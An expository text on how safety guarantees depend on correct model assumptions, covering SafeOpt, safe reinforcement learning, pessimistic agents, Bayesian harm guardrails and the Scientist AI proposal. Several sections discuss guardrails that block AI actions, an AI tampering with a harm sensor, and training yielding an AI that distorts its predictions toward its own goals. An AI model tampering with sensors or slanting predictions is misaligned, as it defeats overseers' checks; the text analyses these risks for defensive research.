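Verdi's unverified code packed client requests into text in a way that let a client insert an extra command, and a badly timed crash while a server was saving its state could lose data. Across the three systems, the consequences included crashed servers and wrong answers to clients. A fault in the tools could also undo a guarantee, since one of them could report a successful verification after the underlying prover had crashed.

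The false assumptions concerned only a small part of the software that the proofs relied on, mostly the interfaces between verified and unverified code. They are therefore easier to look for than errors in a model of a mine or a road. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit called PK that focuses its tests on these interfaces, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Since they designed it after finding the bugs, it may do less well on other systems.

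## Safe exploration with learned models

When the form of a machine's equations is unknown, a controller has to learn them from data, which means trying actions whose effects it cannot yet predict. In *safe exploration*, the controller takes only actions it can already certify as safe, and uses the results to certify more. The certificates depend on an assumption about how smooth the unknown function is. If that assumption is wrong, the controller can certify an action that causes an accident.

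### How SafeOpt expands its safe set

Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause introduced the best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, in 2015. It searches for the best setting of a machine or treatment, such as the gains of a drone's controller. Each setting $x$ has an unknown score $f(x)$, and a test returns this score plus noise. SafeOpt must find a high-scoring setting without ever testing one that scores below a threshold $q$. It starts from at least one setting that its users know to be safe.

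SafeOpt models $f$ as a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. The user chooses a *kernel* $k(x,x')$, which specifies how closely the scores at two settings are related. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2)$, where the *length scale* $\ell$ sets how quickly the relation fades with distance. Standard formulas then turn the test results into a mean $\mu(x)$, which is the best estimate of the score, and a spread $\sigma(x)$, which is small near tested settings and grows away from them. Each round has five steps:

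1. Update the mean and spread with the latest result.
2. Draw a band $\mu(x) \pm \beta\sigma(x)$, with the multiplier $\beta$ large enough that the band contains the whole function with probability at least $1-\delta$. Keep only the part that all earlier bands also allowed.
3. Certify new settings. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the band's lower edge at a certified setting is 1 above the threshold, every setting within $1/L$ is safe too.
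4. Within the certified set, find the settings that might have the best score and those whose test might certify new settings.
5. Of these, test the one with the widest band.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) mention a variant popular in robotics that leaves out $L$ and uses only the band. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the algorithm to several safety constraints at once.

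### The assumption behind the band

The model class is a set of functions built from the kernel. The kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* contains all weighted sums of copies of the kernel, $f = \sum_i \alpha_i k(\cdot, x_i)$, and certain limits of such sums. The norm of such a sum is

$$\|f\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)},$$

which is larger for functions that are taller or more wiggly. Realizability here means that the true function lies in this space and has a norm of at most $B$, a number the user supplies. The multiplier $\beta$ is then $B$ plus a term for noise.

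With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 1 and a single noise-free test at $x = 0$, the spread is $\sqrt{1-e^{-x^2}}$, which is 0.47 at $x = 0.5$. The band there is ±0.47 if $B = 1$, but it would have to be ±1.41 if the true norm is 3. If the test returns 0.8, the mean at $x = 0.5$ is 0.71, so a learner with $B = 1$ computes a lower bound of 0.24 on the score there. This is above a threshold of 0, so the variant without $L$ certifies the setting. But a function of norm 3 can pass through 0.8 at $x = 0$ and fall to −0.65 at $x = 0.5$.

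If $B$ is smaller than the true norm $\|f\|$, the multiplier on $\sigma(x)$ is too small by $\|f\| - B$. With the promised probability, the score is therefore at most $(\|f\|-B)\,\sigma(x)$ below the band's lower edge. This limit goes to zero as $B$ approaches $\|f\|$, so the guarantee degrades gradually if loss is measured by how far a score falls below the threshold.

A wrong length scale can be worse. Suppose the true function is a bump, $f(x) = \exp(-x^2/2s^2)$, and the user assumes a length scale of 1. Taking Fourier transforms gives $\|f\|^2 = s^2/\sqrt{2s^2-1}$.

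| Width of the bump, $s$ | Norm | Band needed at $x = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±0.47 |
| 0.75 | 1.26 | ±0.59 |
| 0.71 | 2.36 | ±1.11 |
| 0.70 | infinite | none is wide enough for the theorem |

The last bump lies outside the space, so the theorem does not apply to it for any finite $B$. A length scale that is too short is safer than one that is too long, because the space for a given length scale contains the spaces for all longer ones.

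### Functions just outside the class

The bumps of width 0.71 and 0.70 never differ by more than about 0.01, so it would be odd if the danger jumped as sharply as the norm does. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, give a bound that covers such cases. They assume that the true function is within $\varepsilon$ of some member of the class at every point, and show that model error can shift the estimated mean by at most

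$$\varepsilon\sqrt{t/\lambda}\;\sigma(x)$$

after $t$ tests, where $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the learner assumes. A valid band needs this extra width, plus $\varepsilon$ for the gap between the truth and the class member.

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, the multiplier has to grow by 1 after 100 tests and by 10 after 10,000. The spread shrinks as tests accumulate, but only near the tested settings. If all $t$ tests are at one setting, the spread there is about $\sqrt{\lambda/t}$, so the extra term is only about $\varepsilon$. Far from the data, the extra term can be much larger. If $\varepsilon$ is known, the widened band restores a graceful guarantee but slows exploration.

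Bogunovic and Krause's main theorems concern *regret*, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best setting, not safety. Over $T$ tests, misspecification adds regret of order at most $\varepsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T}$, where $\gamma_T$ measures how much $T$ tests can reveal about the function. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid regret of order $\varepsilon T$ in general. Their second algorithm achieves nearly the same regret without knowing $\varepsilon$, but this result doesn't carry over to safe exploration, because the algorithm tests wherever the spread is largest among the settings that might still be best, with no safety constraint, and its confidence bands may be invalid.

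### How often the certificates fail

Fiedler and colleagues report that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of replaced the theoretical multiplier $\beta$ with a rule of thumb, often a fixed value of 2, 3 or 4. The older formulas for $\beta$ gave values so large that they could prevent exploration altogether. The newer formulas are tighter but still require $B$, the bound on the norm, and Fiedler and colleagues found no way to derive it from what engineers realistically know about a machine.

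They measured the consequences by running each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each of 100 randomly generated functions, all with norm 10. Each run had 20 tests. The versions that used $B$ aimed for a failure probability of at most 1%.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe test, average | Runs with an unsafe test, worst function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% |
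| $B = 2.5$ (too small) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% |
| $B = 10$ (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 |
| $B = 20$ (too large) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 |

The theorem limits the failure rate to 1% for each function separately. The average for $B = 2.5$ appears to meet this target, but one function fails in 13.4% of runs, and someone tuning a real machine has only one function, which could be that one. Overestimating the norm is safe, but doubling it left two thirds of the runs unable to start.

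Unsafe tests also occurred when the learner had the correct norm but assumed a length scale four times too long. But performance hardly changed when the learner used a squared-exponential kernel on functions generated from a rougher kernel with the same length scale, even though those functions lie outside the learner's space and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Performance can therefore hold up when the theorem doesn't apply, but we can't use the theorem to predict which cases are harmless.

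The problem remains open. The 2026 review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* still lists a correct kernel and a known or estimated norm bound among the requirements for safety, and says it is not always clear how to choose the kernel's parameters for a truly unknown function.

### Estimating the norm or avoiding it

One response is to estimate $B$ from the data. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate 1,000 random functions that fit the test results so far and compute their norms. They discard a few of the largest norms, as many as a statistical theorem allows, and use the largest remaining norm as the bound. They update the bound after every test.

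The theorem requires the true function's norm to be a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is in effect a prior over the functions that could occur in nature, and that nobody can sample from the real distribution of those functions. *PACSBO* (2024), an earlier method, instead assumed that the random functions' norms are on average at least as large as the true one. Both methods replace a guess about one number with a guess about a distribution, which may be easier to get right but is still a realizability assumption.

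In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was below the true norm only twice. The method also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 rounds without an unsafe experiment. However, its guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. With the paper's parameters, it guarantees (with 99% confidence) that a run stays safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, compared with 99% for SafeOpt with a correct $B$.

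Fiedler and colleagues propose dropping the norm from the safety argument altogether. Their algorithm, LoSBO, needs only a bound $L$ on the slope of the function and a bound $E$ on the size of the noise. If a test at $x$ returns $y$, the algorithm certifies every setting $x'$ with

$$y - E - L\,|x-x'| \ge q.$$

The proof is that the true score at $x$ is at least $y-E$, and moving to $x'$ can lower it by at most $L|x-x'|$. The Gaussian process still chooses which certified setting to test next, but a bad kernel can now only slow the search. In the same experiments, LoSBO made no unsafe tests, as expected, since Fiedler and colleagues calculated $L$ from the true functions. It failed to start in only 0.02% of runs and found better settings on average than SafeOpt did with the correct norm.

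A user of a real machine has to get $L$ from another source. If the true slope can reach $L' > L$, a setting judged safe at distance $d$ from a test can score up to $(L'-L)d$ below the threshold, so the guarantee again degrades gradually as the error in $L$ grows. A slope is also easier to discuss with an engineer than a norm. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) describes the first use of the method on a real safety-critical problem, but *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* warns that finding an upper bound on the slope is not trivial.

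The slope can be extreme in the dangerous region. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from a target by $a$ at every step. If $a = 0.9999$, the distance shrinks to almost nothing over 100,000 steps. If $a = 1.0001$, it grows about 22,000-fold. A score based on the final distance is therefore nearly flat on the safe side of $a = 1$ and extremely steep on the unsafe side.

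### Learning how a machine moves

In the problems so far, each test was a separate trial. A learner exploring a machine's dynamics cannot stop between actions, so each action must also leave it in a state it can recover from. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues extended SafeOpt's idea to this case in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They split the dynamics into a known approximate model and an unknown error, and assumed that the error's norm in the space of a chosen kernel is at most $B_g$.

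Their certificate is a *Lyapunov function* $v$, which works like height in a bowl with the target state at the bottom. If every step from any state below height $c$ leads downhill, the system never rises above $c$ and eventually reaches the target. The learner doesn't know exactly where a step leads, so it uses the upper edge of a confidence band on the next height. It proceeds as follows:

1. Find a policy and the largest $c$ for which the upper edge is lower than the current height at every point of a fine grid below $c$, with a small allowance for the gaps in the grid.
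2. Among the states and actions whose next height is certain to stay below $c$ (according to the band), try the one with the most uncertain outcome.
3. Update the Gaussian process and repeat.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the system never leaves the region from which it can recover. After finitely many measurements, the learner has also certified everything that an ideal learner could have certified from the same start with nearly exact knowledge of the certified region.

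If the true norm exceeds $B_g$, the next height can overshoot the upper edge by an amount proportional to the excess. A small overshoot may do no harm, because the policy can correct it at the next step. But a pendulum with a weak motor will fall once it leans beyond a certain angle, so an error at the edge of the region can cause an irreversible failure, as it did for the balancing robot in the previous section.

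The experiment used a simulated pendulum whose approximate model had too low a mass and no friction. The learner enlarged its certified region over 50 measurements, and the pendulum never fell. However, the multiplier was fixed at 2 because the proved value was too cautious. A multiplier of 2 gives a bound that probably holds at each state separately, but the certificate needs the bound to hold at all states at once, so the experiment doesn't confirm the guarantee.

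*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) puts confidence intervals around whole planned trajectories and requires each plan to end in a set where safe actions remain available. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls safe exploration without prior knowledge generally ill-posed, and still assumes a prior model whose error is bounded in the kernel's norm.

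### Errors on the safe side

A model can be wrong and still keep the learner safe. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) use an *uncertain model* $\hat f$, which gives a set of possible next states for each state $x$ and action $u$. The model is *well calibrated* if this set always contains the true next state, $f(x,u)$. Planning in robust Markov decision processes also considers the worst case in a set of models, but here the learner shrinks the set as it explores.

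From this model the learner computes a danger score $G(x,u)$. The score is 1 if the state already violates the constraint, and 0 if the learner can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the model allows to happen. In between, it is higher the sooner a violation could occur. The learner takes only actions with a score of 0. Yang and colleagues observe that this is safe even with a miscalibrated model, provided that for every state and action

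$$\max_{\tilde x \in \hat f(x,u)}\ \min_{u'} G(\tilde x,u') \;\ge\; \min_{u'} G(f(x,u),u').$$

The worst next state that the model allows must be at least as dangerous as the real one. If an action has a score of 0, even the worst next state in the model offers another action with a score of 0. The real next state is no more dangerous, so it does too, and the same argument applies at every later step.

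Suppose a model predicts that a braking car will stop 3 to 5 m short of a wall. If the car stops 7 m short, the model is miscalibrated but pessimistic, and the error is harmless. If the car stops 1 m short, the model is optimistic, and at a slightly higher speed the same error could lead to a collision. But if another car is close behind, stopping too early could be the dangerous error. Engineers therefore need to know which direction of error is safe for each constraint, though they don't need to know the exact dynamics.

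An overly pessimistic bound on how fast the dynamics change can prevent useful exploration. In one simulation by Yang and colleagues, the true bound was 1.73. The learner eventually certified every safe state and action with that value and with 1.90, but with 2.00, a 16% overestimate, it stopped after two rounds, having certified about 1%. Yang and colleagues advise starting with an overestimate and lowering it until exploration works, but never below the true value. However, exploration will usually still work after the estimate has fallen below the true value.

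### Errors that caution hides

A safe learner collects data only from the region it has certified, so even a perfect fit to that data does not show that the model is right outside the region.

Suppose a machine's safety score is 1 at every setting up to 0.9, then falls by 20 per unit. A setting is safe if its score is at least 0. Measurements are noiseless, and the engineers assume that the score never changes by more than 2 per unit. A test at 0 returns 1, which certifies every setting up to 0.5. A test at 0.5 also returns 1, which certifies every setting up to 1.0. But the score at 1.0 is −1, so testing there causes an accident. The two earlier results were the same as a flat function would have given, so no observation contradicted the engineers' assumption before the accident.

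Safe exploration makes this more likely than random testing within the certified set would, because it deliberately tests settings that could extend the set's boundary. Tokmak and colleagues expect functions to be least smooth in unsafe areas, which the learner never samples if all goes well. They estimate the norm separately in small regions around existing tests, so that abrupt changes far away don't make the learner needlessly cautious. But the estimate for a region that reaches past the boundary still relies on data from the safe side.

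The data can show that $B$ is too small but never that it is large enough. Without noise, the smoothest function that fits the results has a norm no larger than the true function's, so if its norm exceeds $B$, the assumption is false. In the earlier example with $B = 1$, a score of 0.8 at $x = 0$ is consistent with the assumption. The learner can detect the error only after making an unsafe test at $x = 0.5$, which returns −0.65 and raises the smallest possible norm to 3.

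Some information about what lies beyond the boundary has to come from another source. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests taking the prior model from a simulator or existing data, in which case $B$ limits the gap between that model and the real system. A simulated crash does no damage, but $B$ must still cover the simulator's errors near real crashes, where engineers have the least data to check the simulator.

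## Agents and guardrails that trust the worst credible hypothesis

A learner can guard against a wrong hypothesis by keeping several and planning for the one that predicts the worst outcome. In the Bayesian version, the learner drops hypotheses whose posterior probability has become too low and judges each action by the most pessimistic hypothesis that remains. If the true hypothesis remains, the real risk cannot exceed the highest predicted risk, even if nobody knows which hypothesis is true. The guarantee fails if the learner drops the true hypothesis or never had it.

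### A pessimistic agent and its mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply this idea to an agent that must avoid disasters its designers cannot list in advance. The agent is a mathematical ideal with unlimited computing power. Each of its world models predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent ranks its models by posterior probability and keeps the fewest top-ranked models whose combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, for example 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

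Such an agent might never try anything new, so it also has a *mentor*, a human or a policy known to be safe, who can choose actions for it. To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random from its posteriors and calculates the value of following that mentor in that world. It asks the mentor to choose when this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or when its worst-case value is zero.

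Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a coin to choose between heads, which has a reward of 1, and tails, which has a reward of 1/2, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. These results hold only in the limit, and they assume that the true environment and the mentor's actual policy both have positive prior probability.

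The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, perhaps one that nobody has thought of. For every world model, the class must also contain a twin that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. While the true environment's twin is among the models the agent keeps, any action that triggers $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another action or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent never triggers $E$ on its own initiative is at least

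$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true environment and $c_E$ is the twin's prior as a fraction of it. If $w(\mu)$ is 1/1,000 and $c_E$ is 1/100, a failure probability of 1% requires $\beta$ = 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter note that an initial period of actions chosen by the mentor could raise the true environment's weight and relax this requirement. If $w(\mu)$ is zero, no amount of experience raises it and the theorem gives no bound.

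Part of the safety result may hold even if no model is true. The proof uses only the true environment's twin, but every other model has a twin too. Until $E$ happens, a twin and its original make the same predictions, so no data can change the ratio of their weights. Suppose the prior gives the twins at least a thousandth of their originals' weight. (A prior based on program length gives them some fixed fraction, because each twin is its original plus the same test for $E$.) Until $E$ happens, the twins then hold at least about 0.1% of the posterior, whether or not any model is true, and an agent with $\beta$ = 99.95% keeps at least one of them.

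However, the test must identify the dangerous action from the history before the agent takes it. This is easy if $E$ is the opening of a particular valve. If $E$ is "an action that will cause an explosion", the test must include a correct account of what causes explosions, and a class that contains no accurate model of the world may well contain no accurate test either. Harmless new events also have twins, so the agent avoids novelty in general and relies on the mentor to introduce it.

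### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies this pessimism to a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and rejects it if the risk of harm is too high. When several theories fit the data equally well but only one is right, a vote among them could miss a danger that only the right theory predicts. The guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate of the risk among them, which can never be lower than the right theory's.

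If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the guardrail can multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then use the harm probability from the theory with the highest product. After enough data, this estimate is never below the true probability of harm, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

An agent's actions change what it observes, so its data are rarely independent. All four steps of the proof for this case use the true theory.

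1. Let $w_t$ be the posterior probability of the true theory after $t$ observations, $P$ that theory's prediction for the next observation and $Q$ the learner's averaged prediction. By Bayes' rule, an observation $z$ multiplies $1/w_t$ by $Q(z)/P(z)$. Since $z$ occurs with probability $P(z)$, the average factor is $\sum_z P(z)\,Q(z)/P(z)$, which is at most 1. A quantity that never rises on average, like $1/w_t$, is a *supermartingale*. The two $P$s cancel only because the theory's predictions are the real probabilities.
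2. A positive supermartingale has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. If the probability were higher, an investor could make an expected profit from a stock whose price never rises on average, by buying at the start and selling once the price had multiplied by $1/\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior never falls below $\delta$ times its prior, $w_0$. This step requires $w_0 > 0$, since otherwise $1/w_0$ is infinite from the start.
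3. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps each theory that holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and those ranked above it. With posteriors of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% and $\alpha = 0.1$, it keeps the first two. Any theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ passes this test, so if $\alpha < \delta w_0$, the true theory stays in the set for ever with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $w_0 = 0$, no positive $\alpha$ satisfies the condition.
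4. The guardrail takes the highest harm probability predicted by any theory in the set. The true theory is in the set and predicts the real probability of harm, so the real probability is no higher.

For example, suppose there are 1,024 equally likely theories and $\delta$ is 5%. Then $\alpha$ has to be below about 0.00005, and the guardrail must reject an action if even one theory with a posterior of 0.00005 predicts too much harm.

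The argument still holds if the theory is only very nearly right. Suppose no course of events is more than $R$ times as probable in reality as under the theory. The theory's posterior then falls below $\delta$ times its prior with probability at most $R\delta$. Like the likelihood ratios discussed earlier, $R$ can grow quickly over a long run. After 10,000 observations, a ratio of at most 1.0001 per observation raises a 1% bound on the chance of failure to 2.7%, while a ratio of 1.001 raises it above 100%, which removes the guarantee.

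Pessimism is especially useful when the data cannot distinguish between two theories. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm *occurs* with one that predicts when a sensor *records* harm. Both fit the data equally well while the sensor works, but if an AI tampers with it, the theory about records fits better. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail probably still includes both theories when the AI first proposes to tamper, and it can block the action if tampering is harmful under the true theory.

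### Bandits that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. Their bandit had ten arms, each described by ten features that were either 0 or 1. Only some features counted towards the reward, and the agent wasn't told which. An arm's average reward was the number of those features that were 1 for that arm. Each reward also included normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeded a set limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The agent preferred arms with high expected rewards, which were also more likely to cause an explosion.

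There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, and the agent began by treating them all as equally likely. Each episode lasted at most 25 steps. Over 10,000 episodes, the researchers compared four guardrails, each of which rejected an arm if its estimated chance of an explosion was above a threshold $C$:

| Guardrail | Harm estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Uses the true list | Almost no explosions when $C$ was small, many at $C = 0.1$ |
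| Averaging | Averages over the posterior | No explosions when $C$ was small, frequent ones when it was larger |
| Rule for independent data | Uses the list with the highest product of posterior and harm | Very cautious, few explosions and low rewards |
| Credible set | Uses the worst list in the set | Depended strongly on $\alpha$ |

Even the cheating guardrail allowed many explosions at $C = 0.1$ because small risks add up. If every action had a 10% chance of an explosion, 93% of episodes would end in one within 25 steps.

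With $\alpha$ close to 0, the credible-set guardrail rejected almost everything, so both explosions and rewards were rare. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as simple averaging. The theorem gives a guarantee only if $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024. For larger values, the guardrail still overestimated harm much more often than the theorem required, but mostly for the safer arms. When an arm had a 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large $\alpha$ usually underestimated that chance.

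The model class always contained the truth, because the hidden list was one of the 1,024 and the agent knew the exact size of the noise. Suppose instead that the real noise had a standard deviation of 1.5. Once the posterior had settled on the right list, the guardrail would calculate a 0.6% chance of an explosion for an arm whose average reward was 2.5 below the limit, when the real chance was 4.8%. Taking the worst list in the set would not correct this, because all 1,024 theories use the same wrong noise level.

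### When the best-fitting theory understates harm

If the true theory is missing, the posterior typically concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in KL divergence. Bengio and colleagues point out that their result for independent data can be adapted by replacing the true theory with these. But the adapted bound applies to the harm that the closest theory predicts, and the real harm may be greater.

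Suppose an accident really happens in one observation out of 1,000. Theory A puts its probability at one in a million and is otherwise exact. Theory B has the accident rate right but predicts everything else slightly worse, at a cost of 0.01 nats per observation. The two theories start with equal probability, and the class contains no others. Theory A's mistake costs

$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001} + 0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999} \approx 0.0059 \text{ nats}$$

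per observation, so theory A is closer to the truth.

After 10,000 observations there have been about ten accidents, while theory A predicts 0.01. Each accident favours theory B by 6.9 nats, or 69 in total. But theory A has gained 100 nats from its better predictions of everything else and another 10 from the observations without an accident, so it is ahead by about 41 nats on average, or odds of around $6\times10^{17}$ to one. Any practical $\alpha$ therefore excludes theory B, and the guardrail estimates the risk at one in a million, a thousand times too low.

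In a single run, chance could put theory B narrowly ahead, for example if there were sixteen accidents instead of ten. This becomes less likely as observations accumulate, because theory A's average lead keeps growing. If the data do not record accidents at all, theory A's lead after 10,000 observations is the full 100 nats.

So the theory closest in KL divergence is not necessarily the safest to trust. Pessimism helps only while the safer theory is still in the set, and updating more slowly can keep it there. With the coarsened posterior described earlier, limited to the equivalent of 100 observations, theory B would keep a probability of about 40%, and a pessimistic guardrail would use theory B's figure. That would be a sensible precaution, but the harm bound does not cover it.

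### What the Scientist AI theorem bounds

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address a different danger, that training might produce an AI with its own goals that distorts its predictions to achieve them. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around a *Predictor* that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior $P_n$, given a fixed prior and $n$ recorded observations.

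Two features of the design are meant to keep the Predictor honest. The training data label most text as a person's claim, so the Predictor has to infer separately whether the claim is true. And training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail withholds any prediction if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm too much compared with giving no answer. This estimate averages over theories, so the guardrail doesn't automatically rely on the worst credible one.

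The theorem limits the probability that training produces a *dangerous* Predictor, meaning one whose use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set amount, $A_{\text{safe}}$. It sorts all possible Predictors into bands according to how well they score on the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network is first initialised at random, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. At every stage of training,

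$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C\,R.$$

If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof adds up the bands. Showing that $R$ and $C$ are small is the difficult part, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors in narrow bands. Finding many would refute a claim that $R$ is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

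Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors in a band made any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence is also doubtful here, because a single false belief, such as that a certain kind of reassurance is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. They reply that such a systematic error should still be rare among randomly initialised Predictors, and that nothing in training favours it. That is plausible for a network with random weights, but if the posterior itself gives the false belief high probability, training leads the Predictor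 towards it.

### Safe according to the posterior

The definition of "dangerous" excludes that case because it measures the increase in the probability of harm under the posterior $P_n$ instead of the unknown true distribution $P^*$. Suppose the harm has a probability of one in two million if the Predictor gives no answers. According to $P_n$, using the Predictor raises this to one in a million, an increase of 0.7 in the log-odds. In reality, the probability rises to one in a thousand, an increase of 7.6. If $A_{\text{safe}}$ is 1, the theorem does not count this Predictor as dangerous.

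This choice makes the theorem possible because training with more computing power can bring the Predictor closer to $P_n$, whereas only better data or a better prior can bring $P_n$ closer to $P^*$. The choice also means that the inequality still holds if every theory in the class is false. Bengio and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse, or a rigged prior or dataset. They add that it doesn't show that the data contain enough information to reveal the relevant hazards.

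Even a perfect copy of $P_n$ requires the further assumption that its guarded use stays within $A_{\text{safe}}$. The guardrail checks one answer at a time, and small increases in risk can add up. If 1,000 answers each add 0.01 to the log-odds, a risk of one in a million becomes about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say that developers have to check or assume, for each deployment, that use stays within $A_{\text{safe}}$. But this condition is again stated in terms of $P_n$, so meeting it would not show that the real risk is low.

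The link to the real world comes from a separate requirement that the class contain at least one correct causal model. To support this requirement, Bengio and colleagues allow theories of any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which should be able to express every known scientific model. An earlier account of the plan, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), takes the same approach, with a prior that falls exponentially with a theory's length in bits. It leaves open which language to use and whether Bayesian methods depend too much on that choice.

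An unrestricted language makes realizability more plausible, but it doesn't make the 2024 harm bound usable. If the shortest correct theory is 1,000 bits long, its prior is about $10^{-301}$, and $\alpha$ has to be smaller still. With an $\alpha$ that small, a guardrail would at first keep an enormous number of theories, some of which would predict disaster from almost any action. Data would eventually help, but if the correct theory outpredicts a very short rival by 0.01 nats per observation, it needs about 70,000 observations to overcome a 1,000-bit handicap in the prior. A computer also can't find the correct theory unless it can evaluate it, which the arguments about embedded agents give reason to doubt.

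### Margins, abstention and partial theories

One of the replies Bengio and colleagues give to the objection that a real Predictor will be imperfect is to add a conservative margin. If the Predictor's estimate is within 0.01 of $P_n$, for example, the guardrail can set its threshold 0.01 lower. This deals with errors of computation, but the margin depends on the gap between the Predictor and $P_n$, and it shrinks as computing power grows. In the example with theories A and B, unlimited computing power would reduce the margin to zero, leaving an estimate of one in a million when the real risk is one in a thousand. A margin wide enough to cover a thousandfold error in $P_n$ would have to come from outside the model.

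Another reply is that the system should abstain when it is uncertain. This works when the posterior is divided between theories that disagree about harm, or between readings of what counts as harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes rejecting an action even if it is dangerous under only some of the plausible readings. But after 10,000 observations, the learner with theories A and B is almost certain of theory A, so it would not abstain. The formal definition of caution in the 2026 paper has the same limit. It counts against the Predictor only cases in which the Predictor is confident and $P_n$ is not, so the Predictor still qualifies as cautious if both are confidently wrong. Abstaining can also be dangerous, for example when a system has to warn people of an emergency, and Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

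A more promising idea is to use partial theories, which describe only the part of the world that matters for a decision. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem in the 2024 paper and suggest it could remove the need for a single theory that is correct about everything. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, each sample from the world model likewise describes only a piece of a causal model.

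Partial theories would solve the example. If the learner compared theories A and B only on how well they predict accidents, theory B would lead by about 59 nats after 10,000 observations instead of trailing by 41, and the guardrail would have the right figure. But that comparison uses about ten recorded accidents. For a disaster that has never happened, the evidence has to come from related events, and someone must decide which events those are. A partial theory can also be wrong about the part it covers. For example, a theory of braking learned on dry roads may leave out ice. None of the three papers proves a harm bound for partial theories, so they are not yet an answer to misspecification.

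## Proofs of safety relative to a world model

In the Guaranteed Safe AI framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model may leave out only what does not matter to the safety specification. The verifier approves an AI output only if the output's predicted effects meet the specification, so the AI itself can remain a black box.

The verifier may produce a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with computing power. In each case, someone must separately establish that the model is adequate, which is harder for some kinds of model than for others.

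### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if engineers could make it work. Each level needs something different from the world:

| Level | World model | What realizability requires | How an error enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the code | New situations resemble the training data | Unnoticed, because nobody wrote the assumption down |
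| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Correct predictions wherever the AI's plans may lead | Through situations that are rare or missing in the data |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against known scientific models | The correct causal model has a probability above zero | Through a mechanism that no hypothesis contains, or a poor approximation of the posterior |
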